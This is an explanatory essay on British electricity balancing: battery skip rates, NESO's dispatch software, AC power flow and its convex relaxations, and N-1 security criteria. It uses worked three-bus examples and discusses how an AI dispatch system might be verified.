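Battery owners have complained for years that the control room passes over their cheaper offers. The usual measure of this is the skip rate. Suppose NESO needs 100 MW and has three offers of 50 MW each: X at £60 per MWh, Y at £70 and Z at £90. X and Y are the cheapest pair, at £6,500 an hour. If the control room takes X and Z instead, it pays £7,500. It has skipped 50 of the 100 MW it should have taken on price, so the skip rate is 50 per cent and the extra cost is £1,000 an hour. If Z had been priced at £71, the skip rate would have been the same, but the extra cost would have been only £50 an hour.

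On a real grid, the difficulty is deciding which offers were available. The operator hired the consultancy LCP Delta in 2023 to develop a method for this. The method divides the day into five-minute periods and lists the cheapest volumes that would have met the energy requirement in each. NESO's *Skip rates* describes how successive stages then exclude volumes that the control room could not have used for energy balancing, including volumes behind a constraint, actions taken for system reasons and changes that would have reversed an earlier instruction. The last stage removes units with notice or minimum running times of more than half an hour.

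NESO defines two skip rates with the same skipped volume but different denominators. The All-Balancing-Mechanism rate divides by all actions, and the Post-System-Action rate, now called the Energy Balancing skip rate, divides by energy actions alone. If the control room in the example had also taken 300 MW of system actions, the first rate would have been 50 out of 400 MW, or 12.5 per cent, and the second would still have been 50 per cent. NESO uses the second, more demanding rate as its headline figure. But it also decides which actions to exclude, so a change of method can lower the rate even if dispatch stays the same.

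### Why the control room skips cheaper offers

Network limits cause some skips. A battery behind a congested boundary can't help with a shortage on the other side. It may also keep selling power that the network can't carry, so NESO has to pay to reverse the sales in successive half-hours. NESO calls this repetitive re-trading and considers it rational for the owner. An engineer may therefore skip the battery's cheap bid to spend less over the whole period of congestion. NESO's shortlist of remedies includes turning down generators before storage, and its consultation on the shortlist runs from 29 October to 26 November 2026.

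Other units may look available when they are already in use. A power station providing frequency response, for example, has to keep room to change its output. In an analysis of causes that ended in April 2026, NESO found that frequency response had a strong effect on the measured rate, and it changed the method accordingly. Pumped-storage plants that keep their turbines spinning in readiness had a moderate effect.

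The control room has also lacked data on how much energy batteries hold. Under what NESO calls the "30 minute rule", owners instead declared how much power their batteries could export or import for 30 minutes. A 50 MW battery could declare 50 MW whether it had 25 MWh or 100 MWh left, so an engineer who needed power for two hours could not tell which batteries could supply it. A change to the Grid Code, GC0166, requires batteries to report how much energy they can deliver or absorb, and owners have until 5 November 2026 to comply.

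The large number of units also slows dispatch. Britain's grid-scale batteries had a combined capacity of 7.5 GW by the end of 2025, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Getting 500 MW from 10 MW batteries takes 50 instructions, which would take an engineer 25 minutes at 30 seconds each. One or two large gas-fired power stations could provide the same amount after a couple of instructions. National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, expected better software to cut the time per instruction from 30 seconds to 10.

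The method also treats each five-minute period separately, so some of the skips it counts can be the right decision. Suppose a battery offers power at £70 when the alternative is gas at £90, but the only alternative that evening will cost £200. Using the battery now saves £20 per MWh, and keeping it for the evening saves £130. An AI system trained to minimise the skip rate would use the battery now, so total cost over the day, subject to the safety constraints, is a better objective for dispatch.

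### The latest figures

The skip rate has fallen, but not steadily. Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports a drop from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) gives an average of 31 per cent for January to June 2026, compared with a target of 30 per cent and a rate of 41 per cent a year earlier. The rate then rose to 39 per cent in July, when the control room skipped 241 of the 615 GWh that it should have taken based on price. NESO suggests that staff sometimes committed slower power stations early as a precaution and held batteries back, then skipped the batteries when conditions changed.

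Batteries accounted for 166 GWh of July's skipped volume. Their skip rate was about 44 per cent, the same as in July 2025, although the volume that should have been used had almost tripled. The rate for large gas stations fell from 38 to 26 per cent over the same period. The data company Modo Energy calculates in *ME BESS GB* that NESO took only 5 per cent of the battery offers that were in merit in August 2026. This is so far from NESO's figures that the two must be counting available offers differently, so the answer to whether batteries are getting a fair chance depends heavily on the method.

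On NESO's July volumes, an extra cost of £20 per skipped megawatt-hour, as in the example, would have totalled £4.8 million, or 1.6 per cent of that month's balancing costs. To save 5 per cent, NESO would have had to eliminate every skip, including the justified ones, and the extra cost would have had to average about £63 per MWh.

### Bulk dispatch

The operator launched the Open Balancing Platform (OBP) in December 2023, mainly to handle the many small units. According to NESO, an older program first calculates the cheapest output for each unit, subject to constraints and response needs, and adds these up to set a target for each group of units. OBP's bulk dispatch optimiser then selects units within a group to meet the target and prepares all the instructions at once. It handles two groups, batteries and other units smaller than 50 MW. *Balancing the Great British electricity system* (Bukhsh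 and Bejan, 2024) describes the research model behind the optimiser. The University of Strathclyde developed that model with the operator.

Bukhsh told the trade magazine Utility Week that engineers check the list of instructions and then either send it with the press of a button or pick out some units and run the program again. OBP's proposals therefore affect the grid only after a person approves them.

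After the launch, Modo Energy reported that the battery optimiser was wrongly dispatching small actions at prices of up to £99,000 per MWh. The operator withdrew the function and relaunched it in January 2024. A bug in an optimiser can cause this sort of error, and a check against a lower bound on cost would catch it. A badly posed problem can also cause it. If an optimiser has to meet its target exactly, and only an extremely expensive unit can supply the last megawatt, the plan is optimal. The gap between its cost and the lower bound is then zero, so the check would miss the problem. A price ceiling would stop such an instruction if the problem specification included one.

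NESO used batteries far more after the relaunch. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, average daily dispatch from batteries rose by 425 per cent and the number of instructions to them by 1,347 per cent. The average instruction therefore moved only about a third as much energy as before, as one would expect if software had made small instructions practical. OBP does not explain the whole increase, because NESO also added control room staff and relaxed its rules on how long batteries could run, and the battery fleet grew. NESO claims no formal guarantee for its choices.

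### Volta and the Grand Optimiser

Volta is NESO's programme to bring machine learning and more advanced optimisation into the control room. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* describes a design in which learned models forecast demand, renewable output and other conditions as ranges of possible paths. A set of optimisers then plans energy and reserve together for the period from 15 minutes to two hours ahead, including which units to switch on at short notice. This would bring a short-term form of central unit commitment to Britain. Operators would receive the results as advice, but the design also includes control signals and "enhanced or automated" decision support, so it is unclear how much the software might eventually do on its own.

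The Grand Optimiser is the part of Volta concerned with how these optimisers should fit together. NESO is developing it with Tapestry, an energy project at X, Alphabet's innovation lab. According to NESO's *The Volta programme*, it will deliver an overall design, a system architecture plan, a roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. These are all design documents, so the project doesn't advise operators or control anything yet, and NESO reports no measured savings from it.

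NESO has also engaged the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, for a Volta project on verification and validation. This is the part of Volta closest to guaranteed-safe AI, but NESO has not named a property that the project will prove. Ahmadi's roadmap, which extends to the second half of 2027, includes periods of shadowing, when new software runs alongside the control room without controlling the grid. Shadowing is valuable because it tests the software on real days, but like any other test, it can miss rare events.

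### What certified optimisers do not cover

An AI system with a guarantee is unnecessary for choosing the cheapest units to meet a fixed requirement. A mixed-integer solver already does this well, and its certificate, the optimality gap, is much easier to check than a property of a neural network. However, that certificate covers only the problem given to the solver.

Dividing up the problem can waste money even when each part is solved optimally. Suppose that X and Y in the earlier example are batteries in one group, Z is a gas power station in another, and the control room asks each group for 50 MW. The battery optimiser chooses X and the gas optimiser chooses Z, both with a gap of zero, but X and Z together cost £1,000 an hour more than X and Y. NESO has planned a National Optimiser within OBP to replace the older program that sets the targets. A single optimisation across all units would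 remove this loss.

People also supply the numbers that the solver takes as given. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a plan for OBP to optimise dispatch within network constraints from April 2026, with engineers still setting the limits. If a limit is too high, the solver can prove that an unsafe plan is optimal. Forecasts can be wrong too. In July 2026, NESO's day-ahead forecasts of national demand were off by 813 MW on average, so a schedule proved optimal for the forecast would usually have been based on the wrong demand. The solver also treats bids as fixed, although owners may change them in response to NESO's dispatch decisions.

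An AI system might do better at these surrounding tasks, such as forecasting, setting limits and deciding when to save a battery for later. A guarantee would also be hardest to obtain for them, because no solver can provide a lower bound on the error in a forecast. The system couldn't simply learn from engineers' past decisions either, because the records include both justified and avoidable skips, often without a clear reason. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland is investigating whistleblower allegations about operational decisions and record-keeping at NESO.

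## Power flow equations as the model of the network

To prove that a schedule is the cheapest within the network's limits, a solver needs a model that calculates line flows from the schedule. The power flow equations are that model. For a given pattern of generation and demand, they give the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line once the grid has settled, but they do not describe the seconds after a fault.

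### The AC equations

The voltage at bus k alternates, so it takes two numbers to describe. The magnitude Vₖ gives its strength, and the phase angle θₖ gives how far ahead it is in its cycle compared with a reference bus. Engineers usually work in "per unit", which means fractions of a base value. A voltage of 1 per unit is nominal, and on a base of 100 MVA, a power of 1 per unit is 100 MW or 100 MVAr.

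A line has a resistance r, which turns power into heat, and a reactance x, which impedes alternating current without consuming active power. Two useful combinations are g = r/(r² + x²) and b = x/(r² + x²). Coffrin, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2015), in *The QC Relaxation*, derive the equations from Ohm's law, the definition of AC power and Kirchhoff's current law, by which the currents entering and leaving a bus are equal. Let δ = θₖ − θₘ be the angle difference between buses k and m. The active and reactive power that leave bus k on the line to bus m are then

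Pₖₘ = g(Vₖ² − VₖVₘ cos δ) + bVₖVₘ sin δ

Qₖₘ = b(Vₖ² − VₖVₘ cos δ) − gVₖVₘ sin δ

On a transmission line, reactance is usually much larger than resistance, so the sine term in the first equation gives most of the active power flow. This power flows from the bus whose voltage is ahead in phase to the one whose voltage is behind. The other term accounts for losses. If we add the power entering the line at both ends, the sine terms cancel and leave g(Vₖ² + Vₘ² − 2VₖVₘ cos δ), which is the power lost as heat. In the second equation, the b term describes the flow of reactive power from higher voltages towards lower ones and includes what the line itself absorbs. The g term is a correction for resistance. A full model also includes transformers and the line's own capacitance.

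At every bus, generation minus demand must equal the total flow leaving on the lines, for active and reactive power separately, which gives two equations per bus. Each bus has four quantities (net active power, net reactive power, voltage and angle), so the engineer fixes two and solves for the rest. Newton's method usually finds a solution quickly, though the equations may have other solutions, some with dangerously low voltages.

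A dispatch is feasible if the equations have a solution in which generators, voltages and lines all stay within their limits. The voltages and angles in that solution are a certificate of feasibility, because a simple program can put them into the equations and confirm that the equations balance.

### The DC approximation

Many calculations use a simpler model based on three assumptions. Every voltage is 1 per unit. Angle differences are small, so sin δ is close to δ in radians and cos δ is close to 1. Resistance is negligible, so g = 0 and b = 1/x. The active power equation becomes

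Pₖₘ = (θₖ − θₘ)/x

and the reactive flow becomes zero. The model is called DC because it looks like the equation for a direct-current circuit, with angles in place of voltages. Its equations are linear, so they fit easily into a unit commitment program.

The DC model's small-angle assumption often matters less than its omission of losses, reactive power and differences in voltage. At 10 degrees, δ exceeds sin δ by only 0.5 per cent, and at 30 degrees by about 5 per cent. Because of the omissions, the model cannot predict voltage collapse, and it underestimates how full a line is. For example, the earlier load of 80 MW and 60 MVAr would fill a line with a 100 MVA limit, but the DC model puts that line at 80 per cent.

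Johnson and Shin (2026) note in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility* that the cheapest dispatch under the DC model is always infeasible under the AC equations. One reason is that generation exactly equals demand in the DC model, which leaves nothing to cover losses. Conversely, Bienstock and Villagra (2023) point out in *Accurate Linear Cutting-Plane Relaxations for ACOPF* that a dispatch that is feasible under the AC equations may be infeasible in the DC model. A DC check therefore can't prove a dispatch safe or unsafe.

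Operators deal with this by correcting the answer afterwards. *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025) describes a common procedure in which the operator chooses generator outputs with the DC model and then solves the AC equations for those outputs. The second step may find no solution, or find one that breaks a limit. Johnson and Shin calculate the lowest possible cost of a repair and conclude that running electricity markets directly on the AC equations would have significant value. For long-term planning, *Improving Operational Feasibility in Large-Scale Power System Planning* (2026) recommends a DC model with losses added, which is still quick enough to solve.

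### The three-bus example in numbers

Each line in the earlier three-bus example has no resistance and a reactance of 0.1 per unit on a 100 MVA base.

| Element | Limit | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Line A–C | 250 MW | |
| Line B–C | 250 MW | |
| Line A–B | 150 MW | |
| Generator at A | 300 MW | £20 per MWh |
| Generator at B | 300 MW | £60 per MWh |
| Town at C | | uses 240 MW |

With these reactances, the DC flow in megawatts is 1,000 times the angle difference in radians. If the generator at A supplies everything and the angle at C is 0, the angles that balance every bus are 0.16 at A and 0.08 at B. The flows are 160 MW on A–C, 80 MW on A–B and 80 MW on B–C. All are within their limits, and the cost is £4,800 an hour.

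Power takes both routes whether or not the operator wants it to. The route through B has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power. This split makes congestion expensive to relieve. If the limit on A–C were 140 MW, the line would be overloaded by 20 MW, and moving 1 MW of production from A to B would reduce the flow on the line by only a third of a megawatt. The operator would have to move 60 MW to clear the overload, raising the cost to £7,200.

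Under the original limits, with every voltage at 1 per unit, the AC equations give flows of 159.8 MW on A–C and 80.2 MW on the other two lines, so the DC model is very accurate for active power. But the lines also absorb about 39 MVAr, and equipment at C has to supply 16 MVAr to hold the voltage there. If C had no such equipment and the town drew 200 MVAr as well as its 240 MW, the DC flows would stay the same, but the voltage at C would fall to about 0.88 per unit, even if the generators kept A and B at nominal voltage. The usual range is 0.9 to 1.1.

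### Why optimal power flow is hard

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest feasible dispatch. It is a linear program under the DC model with linear costs, but it is non-convex under the AC equations.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. When a problem is convex, a solver that can no longer improve its answer by small steps has found the best answer overall. The solutions of the AC equations do not form a convex set. On one line of the example, with both voltages at 1 per unit, an angle difference of 0 degrees gives no flow and 30 degrees gives 500 MW. The point halfway between these is 15 degrees and 250 MW, but the flow at 15 degrees is 259 MW, so the halfway point is not a solution. On a whole network, the feasible dispatches may form separate regions, and a solver that starts in one may never find a cheaper dispatch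 in another.

The problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard* (2014) proves that even deciding whether any dispatch can meet demand on a network with no loops is NP-hard. *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility* (2015) shows that, for general networks, this decision remains NP-hard even when the data contain no very large numbers.

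These results concern the worst case. In practice, interior-point methods, which improve a trial solution step by step, often find very good dispatches on large networks. But they don't bound how much cheaper another dispatch might be.

### Three convex relaxations

A relaxation replaces the feasible set with a larger convex set that contains it. If we replace the nonlinear terms in the equations with new variables wₖ = Vₖ², cₖₘ = VₖVₘ cos δ and sₖₘ = VₖVₘ sin δ, the active flow becomes g(wₖ − cₖₘ) + bsₖₘ, which is linear in these variables. All the non-convexity is now in the relationships between the new variables, and the three main relaxations loosen these in different ways.

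The second-order cone (SOC) relaxation takes the equation cₖₘ² + sₖₘ² = wₖwₘ, which holds because the squares of a sine and cosine sum to 1, and replaces the equals sign with ≤ to make the set convex. But it treats each line separately, so it drops the rule that angle differences must sum to zero around a loop. In the three-bus example with a 140 MW limit on A–C and nominal voltages, it allows A to send about 140 MW directly and 100 MW through B. Its lower bound on cost is therefore £4,800, while the cheapest real dispatch costs about £7,200.

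The semidefinite (SDP) relaxation puts the products of all pairs of voltages into one matrix W. If W comes from actual voltages, it is positive semidefinite (x\*Wx is never negative for any vector x) and has rank one (each row is a multiple of the same row). The relaxation drops the rank condition. The remaining condition links all the buses, so the bound is at least as good as the SOC bound, but it takes more computation.

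The quadratic convex (QC) relaxation keeps the voltages and angles as variables and encloses each sine, cosine and product in a convex region. These regions shrink when the angle limits are tight. For example, if the voltage angles at two buses can differ by at most 18 degrees, the cosine of the difference must lie between 0.951 and 1. Coffrin and colleagues prove that the QC relaxation is at least as tight as the SOC relaxation, and that neither QC nor SDP is always tighter than the other.

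A relaxation is exact if its optimal solution also satisfies the conditions it dropped. The SDP relaxation is exact when its solution matrix has rank one, and the network's voltages can then be computed from that matrix. The SOC relaxation is exact on networks without loops if the operator may deliver more power than customers ask for, or if the voltage limits are loosened. Without such assumptions, optimal power flow can be hard to solve even on loop-free networks.

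The SDP relaxation was exact on several standard test networks, and its early proponents argued that it would be exact for most practical problems. Lesieutre, Molzahn and colleagues found a counterexample with only three buses in *Examining the Limits of the Application of Semidefinite Programming* (2011). Unlike the example above, their network has line resistance, and demand at every bus. With a limit of 60 MVA on one line, the relaxation is exact and the cost is $5,707.07 an hour. When they lowered the limit to 50 MVA, the relaxed solution no longer corresponded to any set of voltages. Its cost was $5,789.87 an hour, while the best dispatch they could find cost $5,812.60.

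Coffrin and colleagues later confirmed with a global solver that the dispatch really is optimal, so the gap comes entirely from the relaxation. They also compared all three relaxations on this network:

| Relaxation | Gap with 30° angle limits | Gap with 18° angle limits |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 1.32% | 4.28% |
| SDP | 0.39% | 2.06% |
| QC | 1.24% | 1.24% |

*Moment-Based Relaxation of the Optimal Power Flow Problem* (2013) solves this counterexample exactly with a larger relaxation that includes higher-degree products of the voltages. However, the number of these products grows quickly with the number of buses.

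### What a relaxation certifies

Suppose a solver finds a feasible AC dispatch for a congested grid at £8,500 an hour, and a relaxation gives a minimum of £8,400. As in the unit commitment example, no real plan can cost less than the relaxed minimum, so the dispatch costs at most 1.2 per cent more than the best one.

A relaxation can also prove that a problem has no solution, because if the larger set is empty, no feasible dispatch exists. *Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow* (2014) points out that an approximation cannot provide such a proof. With one, control room operators would know to stop searching and change the problem, for instance by reducing demand.

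A relaxation never certifies that a given dispatch is feasible. In the example with the 140 MW limit, the SOC relaxation allows 240 MW from A, although this would put about 160 MW on the line to C. If an exact relaxation yields actual voltages, those voltages certify that the dispatch is feasible.

To check safety, a verifier could use a relaxation to find the highest flow on a line instead of the lowest cost. If the highest flow in the relaxed set is within the line's limit, no solution of the power flow equations can overload the line. The verifier would still have to show that a solution exists.

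### Bounds on large networks

Bienstock and Villagra approximate the SOC relaxation with linear constraints. They solve a linear program, find the cone constraints that its solution violates, add a linear constraint (a "cut") that excludes that solution, and repeat. The results below were published in a journal in 2025. A separate interior-point solver found the dispatches, and the gaps are calculated from the reported costs.

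| Buses | Time to find a dispatch | Time to compute the bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,241 | 97 s | 379 s | 2.1% |
| 9,591 (congested) | 43 s | 187 s | 14.3% |
| 25,000 | 57 s | 592 s | 0.4% |
| 70,000 | 241 s | 1,066 s | 0.7% |
| 78,484 (congested) | 1,079 s | 1,008 s | 1.6% |

Network size is not the main cause of a large gap. On the 9,591-bus network, the dispatch's cost may be well above the lowest possible cost, or the bound may be well below it, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

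When demand changes slightly, most of the old cuts remain useful. With each load changed by about 1 per cent, computing the first bound for the 70,000-bus network took 102 seconds. The method also proved in 23 seconds that one modified 9,241-bus network had no feasible dispatch, which three commercial solvers failed to prove with the SOC relaxation.

*Advanced Cutting-Plane Algorithms for ACOPF* (Bienstock and Villagra, 2025) adds cuts based on the SDP relaxation, which reduce the gap on the 9,241-bus network to 1.8 per cent. But when the loads change, the new method takes 308 seconds on this network, compared with 15 for the old one. On a 78,484-bus network, the new method takes 124 seconds and leaves a gap of 0.9 per cent. Solving the standard SDP relaxation directly is much harder. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* (2026) finds this already becoming impractical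 in tests on networks of up to 617 buses, because the relaxation links every pair of buses, including those with no line between them.

Another way to save time is to do the work in advance. *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening* (An, Crozier and Dey, 2026) prepares a linear relaxation for a whole family of similar problems. The average gap is 4.32 per cent, compared with 3.80 per cent when the relaxation is tightened for each problem separately, but the prepared version is about 272 times faster. Faster hardware helps with the search for dispatches. *ExaModelsPower.jl* (Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that solvers on graphics processors can be up to 100 times faster on large problems, although the advantage may disappear when the answer must be more precise.

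A guarantee also requires checking the bound itself. Bienstock and Villagra describe a commercial solver that declared a relaxation of the 70,000-bus problem solved even though its answer clearly violated the constraints. *Activate the Dual Cones* (2026) offers a remedy. As with the £70 price in the unit commitment example, any valid set of prices gives a valid lower bound, even if the prices are not the best ones. A final step adjusts the solver's approximate prices until they satisfy the required conditions exactly, so the resulting bound holds however imprecise the solver's prices were.

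### Inner approximations

An inner approximation is a region entirely within the feasible set, so every dispatch in it is feasible. *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets* (2018) constructs such regions using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem implies that if a continuous function maps a closed box into itself, it maps at least one point in the box to itself.

A single line of the three-bus example shows how this works. With both voltages at 1 per unit, an angle difference δ carries a power p if 10 sin δ = p, which we can rewrite as

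δ = p/10 + (δ − sin δ)

If p is between 0 and 2.4 per unit (240 MW) and δ is between 0 and 0.3 radians, the first term on the right-hand side is at most 0.24 and the second is at most 0.0045, so their sum is between 0 and 0.2445. The function therefore maps the range from 0 to 0.3 into itself, and every p up to 240 MW has a solution with an angle of at most 0.3 radians. The proof covers infinitely many power levels without solving the equation for any of them, much as the frequency band in the earlier toy example covers every sequence of disturbances.

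On a real network, the box has a range for each unknown voltage and angle. *Feasible Path Identification in Optimal Power Flow with Sequential Convex Restriction* (2019) extends the method to line limits. The main computation is inverting one matrix at a known operating point. Because the method assumes the worst case for many terms at once, even if those cases can't occur together, the region may exclude many safe dispatches.

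*Convex Inner Approximations for Safe AC Dispatch With Device Dynamics* (2026) expresses the region as a list of linear inequalities, Au ≤ b, where u is the vector of control settings. Each line's limit on total power is a circle in P and Q, which the method replaces with a 32-sided polygon drawn inside it. This reduces the line's usable capacity by at most 0.5 per cent and never permits an overload. For networks without loops, *Explicit Convex Inner Approximation of TSO-DSO Flexibility Regions* (2026) computes certified regions in seconds.

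This form suits a runtime check on an AI system. Once the region has been computed, the monitor can test a proposed dispatch with multiplications, additions and comparisons. A dispatch outside the region may still be safe, so the monitor could solve the AC equations for that dispatch alone and check the voltages and angles. It would use the backup only if this check also failed.

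## N-1 and probabilistic criteria as the safety specification

A dispatch can keep an intact network within every limit and still overload a line when lightning disconnects another. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule (N is the number of elements in service), which requires the grid to stay within its limits after any single listed contingency. The rule is the natural first candidate for a safety specification because control rooms already apply it and engineers can write it in a few lines of mathematics.

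### The rule in symbols

Let u be a dispatch and K a list of contingencies. After contingency k, let Fₗ be the flow on line l and Vᵢ the voltage at bus i once the grid has settled, and let f(t) be the frequency t seconds after the fault. The dispatch is N-1 secure if the following conditions hold for every k in K:

- Every remaining line carries no more than its post-fault rating: |Fₗ(u, k)| ≤ Rₗ.
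- Every voltage stays within its post-fault range: Vmin ≤ Vᵢ(u, k) ≤ Vmax.
- Frequency stays within its range throughout: fmin ≤ f(t; u, k) ≤ fmax for every t.

In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification ψ is 1 if all of this is true and 0 otherwise. The power flow equations are enough to check lines and voltages, but not frequency, which can reach its lowest point before the grid settles.

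In the three-bus example, the cheapest dispatch takes all 240 MW from A for £4,800 an hour, but it is not N-1 secure. If line A–C fails, all of A's output has to travel through B on line A–B, which can carry only 150 MW, so A may produce at most 150 MW. If B–C fails instead, B's output has to travel through A on the same line, so B may also produce at most 150 MW, and A must produce at least 90 MW. Losing A–B adds no further restriction. The cheapest secure dispatch is 150 MW from A and 90 MW from B, which costs £8,400 an hour, so security adds £3,600 an hour.

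A monitor can check this dispatch by simple addition. Under the DC model, the flows before any fault are 130 MW on A–C, 110 MW on B–C and 20 MW on A–B. When A–C fails, its 130 MW moves to the route through B, which brings A–B to 150 MW and B–C to 240 MW. On a larger network, the lost flow spreads over many lines in proportions that operators can calculate in advance. Under the full AC equations, A–B would also carry about 11 MVAr after the fault, so the dispatch would narrowly fail if the line's limit were 150 MVA instead of 150 MW.

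### Three legal versions

The law in different places disagrees about which contingencies belong on the list, who writes it and what may happen afterwards.

In Great Britain, the list is in NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026), usually called the SQSS. It includes the loss of any single circuit or generating unit, and the largest loss of power into or out of the grid. None of these may cause overloads, instability, or unacceptable voltage or frequency. The standard goes beyond N-1 by including the loss of both circuits of a double-circuit overhead line. After this rarer event, the standard allows up to 1,500 MW of supply to be lost. In bad weather, when such faults are much more likely, the limit falls to 300 MW where this is possible without significant cost.

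The British limits also depend on time. On the 400,000-volt network, voltage must normally be between 95 and 105 per cent of nominal. After a fault it may fall to 90 per cent, or rise to 110 per cent for up to 15 minutes. The grid can count as secure even if some customers are without power. For example, a group that uses less than 12 MW may lose power for a specified time after a single fault.

The EU guideline on transmission system operation requires each operator to draw up its own list of contingencies. The loss of a single line or generator is an "ordinary" contingency and is always on the list. Several losses with a common cause are an "exceptional" contingency, which operators include if the weather makes it much more likely or if its impact would be high. They identify such cases using the *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) from ACER, the EU's agency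 for energy regulators. Simultaneous losses without a common cause are "out-of-range" contingencies.

European operators must repeat the contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. They need not comply with N-1 while switching equipment or preparing a remedy. They also need not comply when the consequences would be only local, unless their government decides otherwise. A verifier without these exemptions would reject some lawful operation.

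The main North American standard, TPL-001, covers planning rather than real-time operation. The industry body NERC writes it and the US federal regulator FERC approves it, as it did in *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020). The standard sorts events into categories, from P0, in which nothing fails, through P1, the loss of one element, to combinations of failures. Planners choose the most severe cases within each category. Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024) describes category P5, which covers faults where a protection system without a backup also fails.

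NERC's *Standard TPL-001-4*, an earlier version, required the system to remain stable without cascading failures, but it allowed the fault itself to disconnect customers. According to FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards*, planners could also rely on disconnecting other customers after a single contingency in limited circumstances.

### Finding a secure dispatch

Security-constrained optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch that also survives the listed contingencies. If u₀ is the dispatch before a fault and uₖ the dispatch after contingency k, the problem is to minimise the cost of u₀ subject to

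gₖ(xₖ, uₖ) = 0 and hₖ(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 for k = 0 and every k in K

where xₖ contains the voltages and angles, gₖ the power flow equations with the failed element removed, and hₖ the limits. The case k = 0 is the intact network.

Each contingency adds another copy of the equations. With 10,000 buses and 1,000 contingencies, the problem has about 20 million equations. Solvers often start with a few contingencies, test the solution against the rest and add any that it fails. A verifier that checks a finished dispatch can examine each contingency separately and in parallel.

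Under preventive security, the dispatch must already be safe for every listed fault, so uₖ = u₀ apart from automatic responses. Corrective security lets the operator change the dispatch after the fault by a limited amount, |uₖ − u₀| ≤ Δₖ. This works because lines take time to overheat. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), a report for the British energy regulator Ofgem, gives the example of a line whose flow is above its continuous rating but within its 20-minute rating, which gives the operator 20 minutes to reduce the flow.

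Suppose line A–B can carry 200 MW for 20 minutes. A can now produce 200 MW and B 40 MW, for £6,400 an hour. If A–C fails, the operator has 20 minutes to move 50 MW of production from A to B. This dispatch saves £2,000 an hour compared with preventive security, but the guarantee depends on what happens after the fault. The verifier must show that both generators can change output quickly enough and that the instruction will reach them. If an AI system gives that instruction, the proof must cover its behaviour on a damaged grid as well as its original dispatch.

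Both the British and the EU rules allow corrective action. The EU guideline also tells operators to consider the risk that a remedy will fail.

### Where the list stops

A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 double losses and about 166 million triple losses. If one power flow calculation takes a hundredth of a second, a single computer needs 10 seconds to check all the single losses, 83 minutes for the doubles and 19 days for the triples. Operators can rule out many combinations quickly and use more computers, but they still have to limit how many simultaneous losses they check for.

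Stopping early seems reasonable if failures are independent. If each element has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that three or more fail in the same hour is about 1 in 6 million. But Bell reports that faults on an overhead line can be 1,000 or 10,000 times more frequent in bad weather. If a storm makes failure 1,000 times more likely for 100 of the elements, the chance of three or more failures among them rises to about 8 per cent.

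One failure can also cause another. For example, power stations that should tolerate the voltage dip from a short circuit may disconnect. Bell notes that every event in the past 20 years that triggered Britain's automatic disconnection of customers involved correlated outages. In North America, *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) describes a new planning standard for extreme heat and cold, which can affect many power stations and lines at once. The new standard fills a gap in TPL-001.

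### The power cut of 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning caused a short circuit on a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second. Losing the line would have been harmless by itself, but the disturbance disconnected generators elsewhere. The operator's technical report at the time gave this sequence:

- About 150 MW of small generators disconnected when the fault disturbed the local voltage.
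- The Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station lost 244 MW.
- The rapid fall in frequency disconnected about 350 MW more of small generators, bringing the total loss to about 1,480 MW.
- The operator held about 1,000 MW of automatic response, enough for the largest single loss it expected. Frequency fell to 49.1 Hz and began to recover.
- About a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped with the loss of another 210 MW. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays automatically disconnected about 1,000 MW of demand.

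More than a million customers lost power, according to Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

A checker that tested each loss separately would have found the grid secure that afternoon. The grid could withstand losing the line, and the operator held enough response to cover the loss of either power station. A usable specification therefore has to define a contingency as a fault together with everything it triggers. The SQSS already does much of this, because its definition of a loss of power infeed includes consequential losses on local networks. But the world model must also predict those losses correctly. If it had predicted that both power stations would tolerate the voltage dip, as the rules required them to, a valid proof would still have led to a false guarantee.

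The loss of the Little Barford gas turbine shows why time matters too. The grid had survived the initial losses, but it had used its response and was not ready for another loss. The SQSS requires operators to make the grid secure again as soon as reasonably practicable after a fault. A formal specification would need a numerical time limit and a rule for what the grid must withstand in the meantime.

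The automatic disconnection worked as a last resort and stopped the fall in frequency. An AI system that balances the grid should therefore have to preserve this defence, even if its guarantee covers only milder events.

### Putting probabilities into the specification

An alternative to a fixed list is to weigh each event by its probability. Bell defines the risk of an operating state as the sum, over all possible disturbances, of probability times impact. Measuring impact as undelivered energy gives the expected energy not served:

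EENS = Σₖ λₖLₖdₖ

where λₖ is how often event k happens each year, Lₖ is the demand it disconnects and dₖ is how long the interruption lasts.

In the three-bus example, suppose A–C fails once in ten years. Under the cheapest dispatch, the failure overloads A–B, which also disconnects, and the town loses 240 MW for two hours. The expected energy not served is 0.1 × 240 × 2 = 48 MWh a year. If each megawatt-hour is worth £20,000 to customers, the expected loss is about £110 an hour, while N-1 security costs £3,600 an hour. N-1 security is worth paying for only when the fault rate is more than about 33 times higher, as it could easily be in a storm.

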